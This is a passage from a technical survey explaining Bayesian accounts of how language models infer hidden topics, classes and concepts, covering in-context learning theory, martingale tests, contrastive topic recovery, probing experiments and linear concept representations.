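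When all the training documents came from one class, extra examples in the prompt did not improve performance. Training on random transitions also failed, although the network saw every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. For the extra examples to help, the documents had to differ from one another while each kept to a consistent pattern.

Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, which is harder to explain. The theorem describes a limit in which order has no effect, so it explains little about prompts this short.

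Xie and colleagues also tested longer examples with GPT-3, on a task where the model supplies the missing end of a passage. Accuracy was 69.8% with five short examples and 70.7% with five long ones. Repeating the short examples to match the length of the long ones gave 69.6%, while ten different short examples gave 71.4%. The ranking fits the theory, but the differences are small.

A transformer may be unable to carry out this inference exactly. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* that the exact calculation takes a chain of matrix multiplications that grows with the number of examples, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They prove that the Bayesian prediction approaches, up to a bias, a weighted vote in which examples similar to the test input count for more. A single attention layer, which combines information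 from earlier tokens, could compute such a vote.

A test for a weighted vote among the prompt's examples used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on the task of judging film reviews favourable or unfavourable. Averaging the examples' labels using the attention weights of the best-matching component reproduced the model's answer up to 89.2% of the time. The two would agree about 79% of the time even if their errors were unrelated, because both are usually right.

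### Reading hidden states from word probabilities

If a model does infer hidden states, a simple tool might recover them from its predictions. Wei, Xie and Ma (2021), in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, work out when this is possible for masked language models, which guess a missing token from the words on both sides. They place a missing token in front of a text x. If a hidden Markov model generated the text, the correct probabilities for that token are

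G(x) = W · P(H|x).

Here G(x) has one entry per word, P(H|x) is the posterior over the hidden state at the missing position, and W has one column of word probabilities for each hidden state. If the columns are linearly independent, so that none is a weighted combination of the others, W has a left inverse W†, and

P(H|x) = W†G(x).

The earlier step that solved for the probability of football from the probability of "goal" is the simplest case. Wei and colleagues conclude that a linear head can compute any yes-or-no label that depends on whether a weighted sum of the posterior probabilities is positive. A linear head is a linear classifier trained on the model's outputs while the model stays fixed.

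States can overlap heavily without violating the rank condition. The word probabilities for football, hockey and cooking are linearly independent, even though the two sports are hard to tell apart. But suppose we add a fourth state, "football and cooking", whose word probabilities are the average of those for football and cooking. A context that is certainly in this state leads to the same predictions as one that is equally likely to be football or cooking, so no method that uses only those predictions can distinguish them.

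The condition also rules out having more hidden states than words. Wei and colleagues consider this limit unrealistic, since hidden Markov models of language improve as they gain states. They relax it in two ways:

- Prompt tuning trains an extra input vector, which acts like an invented word that rules out irrelevant states. The columns then need to be independent only for the states that matter to the task, given a further condition on the transitions.
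- A second generative model adds memory cells whose contents stay fixed throughout the text, such as its subject or mood, while a changing state handles syntax. A classifier with attention can then concentrate on the most informative positions. "Pasture" reveals much more about a text's setting than "the" does.

In simulations with a ten-word vocabulary and 4 to 30 hidden states, prompt tuning consistently outperformed the linear head, especially with more than ten states. On data from the memory model, the attention-based classifier was almost always right.

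These guarantees apply to a model's output probabilities, not to the representation f(x). Because of the softmax, a linear function of the probabilities is generally not a linear function of f(x). So even if a linear head works on the probabilities, a linear probe of f(x) may not recover the same posterior.

### Tasks as topics

*Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) drops the hidden Markov assumption and treats a task much as a topic model treats a topic. A continuous variable θ stands for the task and its format, and good examples are those that make the right θ probable. To find such examples, Wang and colleagues added ten new tokens per task to GPT2-large and trained only their vectors to help the model do the task. They then chose the four examples after which the model gave the new tokens the highest probability.

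The same four examples also worked for other models. Across eight datasets and eight GPT models, accuracy averaged 12.5% higher, in relative terms, than with randomly chosen examples. Replacing the trained tokens with random ones removed the gain. The trained tokens evidently captured something about the task that carries over between models, although better examples could help for reasons other than Bayesian inference.

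### Tasks absent from training

The theory assumes that the prompt's class already occurs in the training data. In-context learning failed when Xie and colleagues tested GINC prompts from five classes absent from that data. Because the theory only lets a model choose among known classes, it cannot explain how a model would learn a new task.

*A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes skill recognition, in which a model chooses among patterns it has already learned, from skill learning, in which it acquires new ones. The survey reviews experiments by Raventós and others that found both. Networks trained on a few linear functions behaved like Bayesian estimators limited to those functions, while networks trained on many behaved like least-squares regression, which can fit functions that were not in the training data.

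One can still describe the second behaviour as Bayesian, because least squares is the limit of Bayesian regression with a very broad prior over all linear functions, but θ is then no longer a class that some training document belonged to. Mao and colleagues also caution that most experiments of this kind train small networks directly on examples instead of on ordinary text. Xie and colleagues suggest another solution. They would split θ into parts such as meaning and syntax so that a model could handle new combinations of familiar parts, though this would mean giving up the single class.

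In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 sequences of coin flips that repeated a short pattern. As the sequences got longer, its output switched sharply from random-looking flips to the pattern. They take this as evidence that the model selects one hypothesis at a time instead of averaging over several, but averaging can also produce sharp changes. Each flip that fits a fixed pattern doubles the pattern's odds against a fair coin, so a pattern with prior odds of one in a million rises from about 3% probability to 97% between the 15th and 25th flips.

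### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of Bayesian prediction that can be checked without knowing the classes. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 or 0.3, and both are equally likely. A Bayesian predictor gives heads a 50% chance. If it simulates a flip and gets heads, its next prediction rises to 58%, and if it gets tails, the prediction falls to 42%. The average is still 50%, because simulated flips contain no new information.

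The martingale property makes this requirement general. Given n observations, the next one must have the same predicted distribution as any later one:

p(Z_{n+1} = z | Z_1, …, Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z | Z_1, …, Z_n) for every k.

Every exchangeable sequence satisfies this property, and by de Finetti's theorem, exchangeable predictions are Bayesian. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial with 100 patients, half of whom have results. If a model's predictions lack the property, its forecast for the trial can depend on which patient's missing result it fills in first.

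One study had several models, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, continue sequences of random data, and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian reference model. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed in two of three settings. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly with more data than it should have.

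Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They emphasise the shorter continuations because small errors accumulate. For example, a 1% chance of an error at each step gives a 63% chance of at least one error over 100 steps.

Their conclusion applies to Bayesian models in which the examples are exchangeable, but the theory of Xie and colleagues doesn't use such a model. If the hidden state in the football and cooking language persists from word to word with probability 0.9, then after "goal" the exact Bayesian prediction gives "goal" a 42% chance of coming next but only a 27.5% chance of appearing at a given position far ahead, because the subject may have changed by then. This predictor fails the martingale test even though it follows Bayes' rule. A model trained on ordinary documents could fail for the same reason if it processes a list of examples as text in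 which order matters.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models violate exchangeability and ask how much this reduces accuracy. They measure the extra log loss of a model's predictions compared with Bayesian predictions, and prove that the expected loss from using one arbitrary order of the examples equals the loss after averaging over orders plus a non-negative penalty for order sensitivity.

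For two Qwen2.5 models that had seen 256 random binary digits, the extra loss was only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction, after a small adjustment that keeps every probability above zero. But with that much data, copying the observed frequencies gives nearly the same predictions as Bayes' rule. Short sequences distinguish the two better, and on those the models came closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the observed frequencies. The frequencies are a weak baseline there, though, because they give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't yet appeared.

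In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then levelled off. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt beforehand greatly reduced the drift. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it. Answering one question repeatedly also doesn't test whether a model can infer a task from different examples.

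Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these results. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) finds no consistent evidence that language models make coherent Bayesian predictions in practice. *Position* (2026) argues that Bayesian behaviour may hold under some conditions and fail under others, and that the tests are sensitive to prompt wording.

All these tests compare predictions, so even a perfect score would not show whether the model represents a latent class internally. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this more directly by intervening on a model's internal vectors while the model infers a concept from examples. It reports a subspace (a limited set of directions) that carries information about the task and that the model uses during inference. This subspace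 could hold either posterior probabilities or a single best guess.

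## A mixture of topics in each text

If a text can mix topics, its hidden variable is a list of topic proportions, and the posterior is a distribution over all the lists that could have produced the words. Take "goal salt" in the four-word language of football and cooking, and let θ be the share of football. If every text has one class, θ is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. If texts mix the two topics and every split is equally likely before any words are seen, splits near the middle are the most probable after "goal salt". The average of θ is 0.5 under both models, but its standard deviation is 0.5 for one-class texts and 0.25 for mixed ones. A theory of mixtures has to specify whether a representation encodes only the average of θ or also its spread.

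### Real and spliced documents

Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models*, studied a network that learns to recognise whether two pieces of text come from the same document. Their method has four steps:

1. Split each document into two halves.
2. Half the time, keep the true halves together and label the pair 1. Otherwise, join the first half to the second half of another document and label the pair 0.
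3. Train a network f to predict the label from the two halves, using squared error.
4. Choose some fixed texts l₁, …, l_M, called landmarks, and describe any new text x by its M scores f(x, l) / (1 − f(x, l)).

The best possible f gives the probability that a pair is real, so each score is the odds that x and the landmark belong together. Since real and spliced pairs are equally common, Bayes' rule turns these odds into

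g(x, l) = P(x, l) / (P(x) P(l)),

where P(x, l) is the probability that one document has the halves x and l. A score above 1 means that the two occur together more often than chance would pair them. Non-negative contrastive learning fits the same ratio with a dot product, but here the network can compute it in any way.

### Recovering a single topic

Tosh and colleagues begin with documents that have one topic each. Their first lemma is

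g(x, l) = Σ_k P(k|x) · P(l|k) / P(l), with the sum over topics k.

The proof starts from the two halves being independent given the topic, so P(x, l) = Σ_k P(k) P(x|k) P(l|k). Dividing by P(x)P(l) gives the ratio g(x, l), in which P(k)P(x|k)/P(x) equals P(k|x) by Bayes' rule.

Each score is therefore a weighted sum of the posterior probabilities, with weights that depend only on the landmark. In the four-word language, "goal" has probability 0.5 under football, 0.05 under cooking and 0.275 overall, so its weights as a landmark are 0.5/0.275 = 1.818 and 0.05/0.275 = 0.182. The weights for "salt" are the same numbers in reverse. The one-word text "goal" scores 1.669 against the landmark "goal" and 0.331 against "salt". Solving the two equations for the posterior gives

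P(football|x) = (5/9) × 1.669 − (1/18) × 0.331 = 0.909,
P(cooking|x) = (5/9) × 0.331 − (1/18) × 1.669 = 0.091.

The coefficients 5/9 and −1/18 work for every text, so a linear map recovers the posterior from the scores. Such a map requires at least as many landmarks as topics, and their weights must be linearly independent. In practice, the weights must also differ substantially. With "goal" and "team" as landmarks, the probability of cooking is 22.5 times the "team" score minus 22 times the "goal" score, so an error of 0.01 in either score shifts the probability by more than 0.2.

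Some spliced pairs join, by chance, two halves that are both about football. These class collisions weakened the bounds of Arora and colleagues, but they do no harm here because the formula for g already allows for them. *Contrastive Estimation Reveals Topic Posterior Information to Linear Models* (2021), the revised journal version, points out this advantage.

The proof relies only on the halves being independent given the hidden variable, so it also covers texts in which word order matters within each half, and any hidden variable with finitely many values, such as a fixed list of mixtures. A follow-up, *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models* (2020), shows that an exact representation never needs more dimensions than the hidden variable has values.

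### From one topic to a mixture

Topic proportions vary continuously, so no finite list of probabilities completely describes their posterior. Tosh and colleagues instead recover the posterior's moments, which are averages of products of the proportions, such as the average of θ or of θ².

If a document devotes a share θ to football, each word is "goal" with probability 0.05 + 0.45θ. The score against the landmark "goal" is the posterior average of this expression divided by 0.275, so it depends only on the posterior average of θ. If every split is equally likely beforehand, the text "goal" scores 1.223 against "goal" and 0.777 against "salt". The same linear map as before converts these scores to expected topic shares of 0.636 and 0.364. A single football word makes a one-class text 91% likely to be about football, but it raises the expected share of football in a mixed text only to 64%.

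Longer landmarks can be used to measure the spread of θ. The landmark "goal goal" has probability (0.05 + 0.45θ)², which involves θ². After "goal salt", the next word has the same probabilities whether texts have one class or mix topics, with every split equally likely. But the probability that the next two words are both "goal" is 12.6% for one-class texts and 8.9% for mixed ones. In general, landmarks of m words can be used to measure moments of θ up to degree m.

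The main theorem assumes that every topic has an anchor word and that mixtures containing every topic have positive probability. For K topics and any degree d, there are then C(K + d, d) landmarks, where C denotes the number of combinations, and a linear map from their scores gives the posterior average of any polynomial in the proportions up to degree d. With 20 topics, this requires 231 landmarks for degree two and 1,771 for degree three. With 100 topics, it requires 5,151 and 176,851. Since polynomials can approximate any continuous function of the proportions, enough landmarks can in principle recover the average of any such function.

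Anchor words make the proof simple. A landmark made of two copies of one topic's anchor word and one copy of another's has a probability proportional to θ₁²θ₂, so its score is a multiple of a single moment. But the linear map also worked for the four-word language, which has no anchor words. *Understanding The Robustness of Self-supervised Learning Through Topic Modeling* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proves that it is enough for the topics' word distributions to be linearly independent. Anchor words are also a common condition for the separate problem of learning the topics themselves.

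They also extend the result from pairs to missing words. If A is the table of word probabilities with one column per topic, the correct probabilities for one missing word are

p(·|x) = A · E[θ|x],

where E[θ|x] is the posterior average of the topic proportions. When the columns are independent, the pseudo-inverse of A recovers that average. In the four-word language, this is the earlier formula (p(goal|x) − 0.05) / 0.45, which now gives the expected share of football instead of the probability that the text is about football. Predicting t missing words jointly gives all moments up to degree t.

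None of these formulas contains the prior over mixtures, so applying them to correct predictions requires knowing the topics but not how documents combine them. But the guarantee, like Wei and colleagues' results on hidden states, applies to the output probabilities, not to a linear probe of f(x).

### Recovery in practice

Exact recovery requires perfect scores. In the journal version, Tosh and colleagues bound the damage from imperfect ones:

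error ≤ (‖v‖² (1 + g_max)⁴ / σ²) · (ε + √(2 log(2/δ) / M)).

The left side is the mean squared error of the best linear readout. On the right, v holds the coefficients of the quantity to be recovered, g_max is the largest score, σ is small when the landmarks are nearly redundant, and ε is the excess training loss. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ when there are enough random landmarks. They suspect that the dependence on g_max is too pessimistic. With 20 equally common topics and one topic per document, scores can reach 20, which makes (1 + g_max)⁴ equal to 194,481. The bound is then too loose to be useful with a thousand landmarks, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

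Simulations with 20 topics and documents of about 100 words used 1,000 single words as landmarks. The scores became less informative as topics grew more similar and, generally, as documents became more evenly mixed. More training documents usually helped. For single-topic documents, the networks consistently identified the right topic, but their estimates of the proportions were less exact.

Tosh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on several kinds of document vectors from real text. Contrastive vectors did best at sorting news articles into four categories, especially with few labelled examples. Averages of word2vec vectors, which give each word one fixed vector, did nearly as well. The topic proportions from LDA did poorly in the 2020 tests, and compressing word counts by singular value decomposition, as LSI does, made the counts less useful. The word2vec averages did best at classifying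 film reviews as positive or negative. Tosh and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends less on topic than a news category does.

A variant without landmarks trains two networks so that exp(f₁(x)·f₂(x′)) equals the score, and uses f₁(x) as the document's vector. This is much closer to a language model, which also exponentiates dot products. The variant usually classified documents better than the landmark scores did, even though it was worse at telling real pairs from spliced ones. Its theory remains an open question in the journal version. The earlier version used the approximation exp(f₁·f₂) ≈ 1 + f₁·f₂, which would make f₁ roughly a linear function of the scores, but this is accurate only when scores are close to 1. For the text "goal", the approximation replaces the score of 0.331 against "salt" with −0.107.

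Luo and colleagues tested whether a network does better than statistical inference that assumes the wrong kind of mixture. They generated documents from four topic models and trained networks to predict a missing word. On documents from one model with correlated topics, the network's estimate of the average topic proportions was 0.049 away from the reference posterior in total variation, which ranges from 0 to 1. Inference that wrongly assumed LDA was 0.122 away, and inference that assumed a different correlated-topic model was 0.315 away. The network had an advantage because it had seen at least 720,000 documents from the correct model and could learn from them how topics combine. The researchers also used the true word table to read out its answer.

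### De Finetti's theorem and next-word prediction

Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for ordinary next-word prediction without assuming any particular topic model. By de Finetti's theorem, an exchangeable sequence has the probability

p(x₁, …, x_{n+1}) = ∫ p(θ) p(x₁|θ) ⋯ p(x_{n+1}|θ) dθ.

Now divide both sides by p(x₁, …, x_n). The left side becomes the probability of the next word. On the right, Bayes' rule combines the prior and the first n factors into the posterior, which leaves

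p(x_{n+1}|x₁, …, x_n) = ∫ p(x_{n+1}|θ) p(θ|x₁, …, x_n) dθ.

A perfectly trained language model must therefore match the right side of the equation after every word, as if it updated a posterior over θ each time. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model's representation should contain enough information to reconstruct that posterior.

The theorem doesn't cover grammar, which depends on word order, but Zhang and colleagues argue that parts of language are partially exchangeable, meaning some items can swap places within a group. For example, a list of fruits, and sometimes the sentences of a paragraph, can be reordered without changing the topic. The researchers expect the argument to extend to other properties that depend little on word order, such as a text's author or sentiment.

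Even for exchangeable text, the theorem implies only that θ is some unknown distribution over words. The assumption that θ is a mixture of a few topics comes from LDA. Real models may also treat exchangeable data as if order mattered, as Falck and colleagues found with coin flips and random numbers.

Zhang and colleagues derive a similar formula for masked models such as BERT. In that formula, all the missing words in a passage share one posterior, given the visible words. A next-word predictor has to update its posterior after every word, so they consider its objective more expressive. They wanted to know whether next-word predictors would also represent topics better.

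### Reading topic proportions from a model

Zhang and colleagues tested the argument on data that meets its assumptions. They generated 10,000 documents of 100 words each from an LDA model with five topics and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. They trained a four-layer autoregressive transformer, which predicts each word from the previous ones, and a small BERT of similar size. They then trained a linear probe with a softmax to predict each document's true topic proportions from the network's representation. The probe's accuracy is the share of new documents for which it identified the largest topic. A larger α makes the mix of topics within each document more even.

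| Source of the prediction | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive transformer | 82.8% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 51.5% | 46.6% |
| LDA | 87.0% | 82.6% | 79.6% |
| Word-embedding baseline | 85.8% | 80.9% | 79.4% |

LDA is a strong baseline here because an LDA model generated the data. The transformer identified the largest topic less often than LDA did, but at α = 1 both had the same squared error on the full topic proportions, 0.045. BERT fell far behind when documents mixed topics evenly, which fits the idea that a next-word predictor learns more about topics than a masked-word predictor.

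The word-embedding baseline gives every word a fixed vector and learns these vectors together with the probe, using the true proportions as labels. It beat both language models at every setting except α = 0.5, where BERT came within about two points of it, a gap smaller than the combined error margins. A probe can therefore read topics accurately from words taken one at a time. In the latent class model, this follows from Bayes' rule, because each word adds its own term to the log-odds of a class. So if a language model only recorded which words had occurred, a probe could learn to infer the topics from that record, and its high accuracy would be weak evidence about what the model had learned.

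Zhang and colleagues answered this objection with a control experiment. They generated five datasets, each from a different topic model, and trained a transformer and a BERT on each. For every network, they trained five probes, one for the topics of each dataset. If a network only gave each word a distinctive vector, a probe should work about as well on the other datasets as on the one the network was trained on. The transformers' probes did well only on the dataset the network was trained on. BERT showed the same pattern more weakly.

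This is good evidence that the transformer's representation reflects the topics of its training data, but it doesn't show how the transformer combines information from the words in a document. A network could learn word vectors that record only which topics each word suggests, average them over the document, and still pass the control. In exchangeable text, such an average may be a good approximation to Bayesian inference, so the two are hard to tell apart with these data.

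For natural text, Zhang and colleagues fitted LDA to about 18,000 newsgroup posts and to WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million tokens. They used LDA's proportions as the target, since the true ones are unknown. The probes identified LDA's largest topic at these rates:

| Model | Newsgroups, 20 topics | Newsgroups, 100 topics | Wikipedia, 20 topics | Wikipedia, 100 topics |
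|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61.4% | 42.3% | 86.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-2 large | 62.4% | 43.1% | 88.5% | 74.2% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 62.6% | 43.3% | 87.3% | 70.4% |
| BERT | 56.3% | 38.6% | 84.9% | 72.4% |
| GPT-2 with random weights | 27.3% | 13.8% | 58.1% | 32.9% |

Training added between 28 and 41 percentage points to GPT-2's accuracy. The untrained network still reached 58.1% on Wikipedia with 20 topics, so a large part of the accuracy there comes from the words themselves. The main comparison on natural text has no word-embedding baseline, so it doesn't show how well a simple average of trained word vectors would do. Llama 2 has over fifty times as many parameters as GPT-2 but hardly improves on it, perhaps because the target is LDA's description of a document, which a better model may not match more closely.

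Zhang and colleagues also compared 100 positions within the newsgroup posts. The probe predicted topics better where GPT-2 predicted words better, and this relation held after they adjusted for position and for how predictable each document was. Early layers encoded the topic proportions about as well as late ones.

Another test is whether adding a topic model improves a language model's predictions, as it should if the language model fails to pick up topics. *Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models* (Zheng, Vafa and Blei, 2023) compared four such combinations with a plain LSTM and found that none predicted better. Earlier studies had reported gains, but some had given the topic component the whole document, including words still to come, or had limited the plain model to the current sentence. A probe of the plain LSTM showed that its hidden states already contained topic information, which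 made the added component redundant.

Both probing studies needed a separate topic model to define the topics. Zhang and colleagues would prefer a method that finds a language model's own topics without one. Sparse autoencoders are a candidate, and *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) interprets them as topic models.

### What a good predictor has to keep

Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, generalise the argument beyond topics. They call a summary s(x) of a context predictive sufficient if it predicts the next item as well as the whole context does:

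p(y|x) = p(y|s(x)).

A perfect predictor's representation must have this property, since the model computes its prediction from nothing else. They identify three cases in which one can say what such a summary contains:

- **Exchangeable data.** The summary is a sufficient statistic, which captures everything the data reveal about the hidden parameter. For coin flips, this is the number of heads and tails. LDA belongs here, although its sufficient statistics are less compact.
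- **Latent state models.** In a hidden Markov model, for example, the posterior over the next state suffices.
- **Discrete hypotheses.** One of a finite set of sources produced the whole sequence, and the posterior over sources suffices. The latent class model is an example.

In the exchangeable case, they go further and argue that any representation that yields perfect next-item predictions is a sufficient statistic, and so determines the whole posterior. But the equivalence behind this proof requires a summary that can predict everything that follows, which is harder than predicting only the next item.

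The four-word language provides a counterexample. Suppose again that texts mix football and cooking and that every split is equally likely beforehand. After "goal salt", and after the same two words repeated ten times, the expected share of football is 0.5, so the next-word probabilities are identical. But the longer text leaves much less doubt about the share, with a standard deviation of 0.13 instead of 0.25. This difference affects predictions only after another word. If that word is "goal", the probability of a further "goal" rises from 27.5% to 32% after the short text and to 29% after the long one. A representation that only lists next-word probabilities predicts perfectly at every position without recording this doubt. A transformer can use the earlier words again at later positions, so its last layer doesn't have to record the doubt either.

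The experiments suggest that transformers often keep more information than the next prediction requires. Zhang, Li and Griffiths trained three-layer transformers on random numbers from normal distributions with unknown mean and variance. Predicting the mean was enough to minimise the training loss, but linear probes also recovered information about the variance. The probes also worked on sequences from a shifted source, centred on 5 instead of 1. Higher moments of the posterior were harder to recover, and a probe with a hidden layer recovered them better than a linear one.

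They also checked whether the network had simply stored the numbers. Its 128-entry representation after the tenth number had ample room for all ten, but probes recovered the first nine only roughly and the tenth exactly.

For a hidden Markov model with four states and 64 tokens, a probe of the network's current representation recovered the most probable next state 90.8% of the time. After the network read one more token, a probe recovered this old forecast only 66.6% of the time, while accuracy for the updated posterior was 86.5%. The network apparently replaces its forecast as it reads. Accuracy for the old forecast varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points.

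In the test of discrete hypotheses, each sequence consisted of points drawn from one of 784 possible rectangles. After 50 points, a probe identified the right rectangle 99.5% of the time when the grid was even and 88.5% when it was uneven. After 20 points, its accuracy was 87.3% and 66%, respectively. The number of points and their smallest and largest coordinates determine the entire posterior, so these five numbers would be enough to represent it, and the results don't show that the network stores 784 probabilities.

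### Topics in a transformer's embeddings and attention

These arguments describe what a perfect predictor computes, whatever its design. In *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, Li, Li and Risteski (2023) ask where a transformer stores its knowledge of which words belong together. They consider the word embeddings, which represent words as vectors before the network uses their context, and attention, which forms a weighted average over the words of a text. A value matrix determines what each word contributes to this average, and attention weights determine how much it counts.

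The proofs require strong simplifications. Topics share no words, and all words within a topic are equally likely. Each document uses a fixed number of topics in equal shares and is infinitely long, so its word frequencies exactly match the words' probabilities. The transformer has one layer, without the standard residual connections and normalisation. It is trained to fill in missing words using a squared loss instead of the usual log loss.

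In the first theorem, the attention weights are equal for all words, and only the embeddings can change. At the optimum, the dot product between two embeddings is larger on average for words that share a topic than for words that don't. But the average within a topic includes each word's dot product with itself. Embeddings that are all perpendicular therefore also satisfy the theorem, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, even though they contain no information about topics. In an infinitely long document, the network can copy the observed word frequencies without representing which words go together. In a short document, that information helps, because a football text is likely to contain football words that haven't appeared yet.

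The second theorem keeps the embeddings fixed and perpendicular and trains the value matrix. With a very small penalty on large weights, there is a unique optimum, in which each word contributes equally to the predictions for all words in its topic and by a smaller constant amount to the rest. The penalty favours this solution because spreading a weight evenly over ten words gives a tenth of the sum of squares that putting it all on one word does. In this idealised setting, the penalty produces the topic structure, since copying predicts just as well.

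For the third theorem, Li and colleagues fix that value matrix and train the attention weights. As the total number of topics and the number per document both grow, with each document using only a small fraction of the topics, words come to give more attention on average to words of the same topic than to words of other topics. With the usual masking settings, the ratio of same-topic to other-topic attention is between about 0.6(τ − 1) and about 5,900T, where τ is the number of topics per document and T is the total number of topics. This range is extremely wide, but its lower end exceeds one when a document has three or more topics.

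Training the value matrix first is a simplification with some support. When all weights start near zero, the value matrix receives larger updates at first, so it grows before the attention weights change much. Li and colleagues observed these two stages in a one-layer network and, approximately, in a four-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia. The stages usually aren't visible with common default settings.

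They then examined pretrained models, using LDA with 100 topics on Wikipedia to group the words. They kept only the most typical words and assigned each to one topic. The following ratios compare pairs of different words from the same topic with pairs from different topics:

| Model | Similarity of embeddings (cosine) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| ALBERT | 5.64 | 1.33 |
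| BART | 2.80 | 1.35 |
| ELECTRA | 5.98 | 2.14 |
| RoBERTa | 6.44 | 1.40 |
| BERT with random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Unlike the first theorem, these comparisons exclude a word's similarity to itself, so they do show that related words have similar embeddings. The effect varies greatly in size and is only modest for BERT's embeddings.

Words on the same topic also tend to occur in the same texts, which could explain the pattern without topics. To check this, Li and colleagues compared 105 same-topic word pairs in BERT with the 105 pairs that occurred together most often. The same-topic pairs had more similar embeddings (an average cosine of 0.468 against 0.316) but slightly less attention between their words (0.0066 against 0.0075). Li and colleagues conjecture that simple co-occurrence counts can't fully explain the topic structure. Indirect co-occurrence might still explain it, since LSI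 links words such as "car" and "automobile" from word counts alone.

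## Several discrete concepts at once, encoded as log-probabilities

Besides its topics, a football report has a language, a tense and an attitude to the home team. Topic proportions describe these properties poorly because they divide a text's words among topics, whereas a single sentence can be in French, in the past tense and hostile to the home team. A third group of theories therefore gives each text several concepts, each with its own value. A configuration assigns a value to every concept, so m binary concepts have 2^m configurations.

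Treating each configuration of concepts as a latent class would give the latent class model again, with an enormous number of classes. The newer theories add that each binary concept has its own direction in the representation, whatever values the other concepts take, and that a text's position along that direction depends on the logarithm of the concept's posterior probability.

### Why a concept gets one direction

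*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) studies binary concepts under the strong assumption that every token reveals the value of every concept. For example, "king" is royal and male, and "queen" is royal and female. A context settles only some concepts. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the next word is royal but could be male or female.

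The softmax form gives

log [p(king|x) / p(queen|x)] = f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen)).

Their first theorem assumes that this log-ratio is the same in every context that leaves gender open, and the same for every pair of tokens that differ only in gender. This holds if the concepts are independent. If 60% of the people in the texts are male, the log-ratio is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, for "king" and "queen" as well as for "man" and "woman". Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

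f(x)·[(g(king) − g(queen)) − (g(man) − g(woman))] = 0

for all contexts that leave gender open. The two differences therefore agree in every direction that these contexts span, which would explain why "king" minus "queen" often resembles "man" minus "woman" in trained models.

The assumption that concepts are independent rarely holds exactly. Rulers in old chronicles are more often male than their subjects, for example, so royalty and gender are dependent. For dependent concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove a weaker result: the differences for one concept lie in a low-dimensional subspace. The theorem is also uninformative when both values are equally common, because the log-ratio is then zero and neither difference has any component in the directions concerned.

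The theorem doesn't cover contexts that settle the gender, because the ratio would involve the logarithm of zero. For these contexts, Jiang and colleagues study gradient descent, which has to keep increasing a dot product to make "king" ever less likely after a context about a woman. They prove that, in a simplified version of this problem, the differences for all pairs gradually turn toward one shared direction.

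This second explanation may matter more in practice. In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies, nothing required the log-ratios to match, yet the differences for each concept still had average cosines of 0.97 or more. The pattern was weaker in LLaMA-2's output vectors, where differences for the same concept were partly aligned and those for different concepts were nearly perpendicular.

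### Deriving the log-posterior

In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu and colleagues drop the assumption that a token reveals its concepts. Their model predicts with the usual average over hidden values, with a configuration c in place of a class. Setting this average equal to the softmax and taking logarithms gives

f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x) = log Σ_c p(y|c) p(c|x),

where Z(x) is the softmax total. The logarithm of a sum doesn't split into the logarithms of its terms, so the right side isn't yet linear in log p(c|x). The proof gets around this with Bayes' rule, which says that for every single configuration

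log p(y|x) = log p(c|x) + log p(y|c) − log p(c|x, y).

The left side doesn't depend on c, so averaging the right side over configurations changes nothing. With p(c|y) as the weights, the result is

log p(y|x) = Σ_c p(c|y) log p(c|x) + b(y) − h(y, x),

where b(y) = Σ_c p(c|y) log p(y|c) is the same for every context, and h(y, x) = Σ_c p(c|y) log p(c|x, y) is not. Subtracting the same equation for a reference token y₀ removes Z(x):

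f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = Σ_c [p(c|y) − p(c|y₀)] log p(c|x) + [b(y) − b(y₀)] − [h(y, x) − h(y₀, x)].

If the representation has d entries, d such equations can determine it. Solving them gives

f(x) = A · [log p(c|x)] + b − r(x).

Here [log p(c|x)] lists the log-posteriors of all configurations, the mixing matrix A has one column per configuration, and r(x) collects the h terms. Everything so far is exact. The theorem's claim is that r(x) is negligible, which would make the representation a linear function of the log-posteriors.

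The proof uses five conditions:

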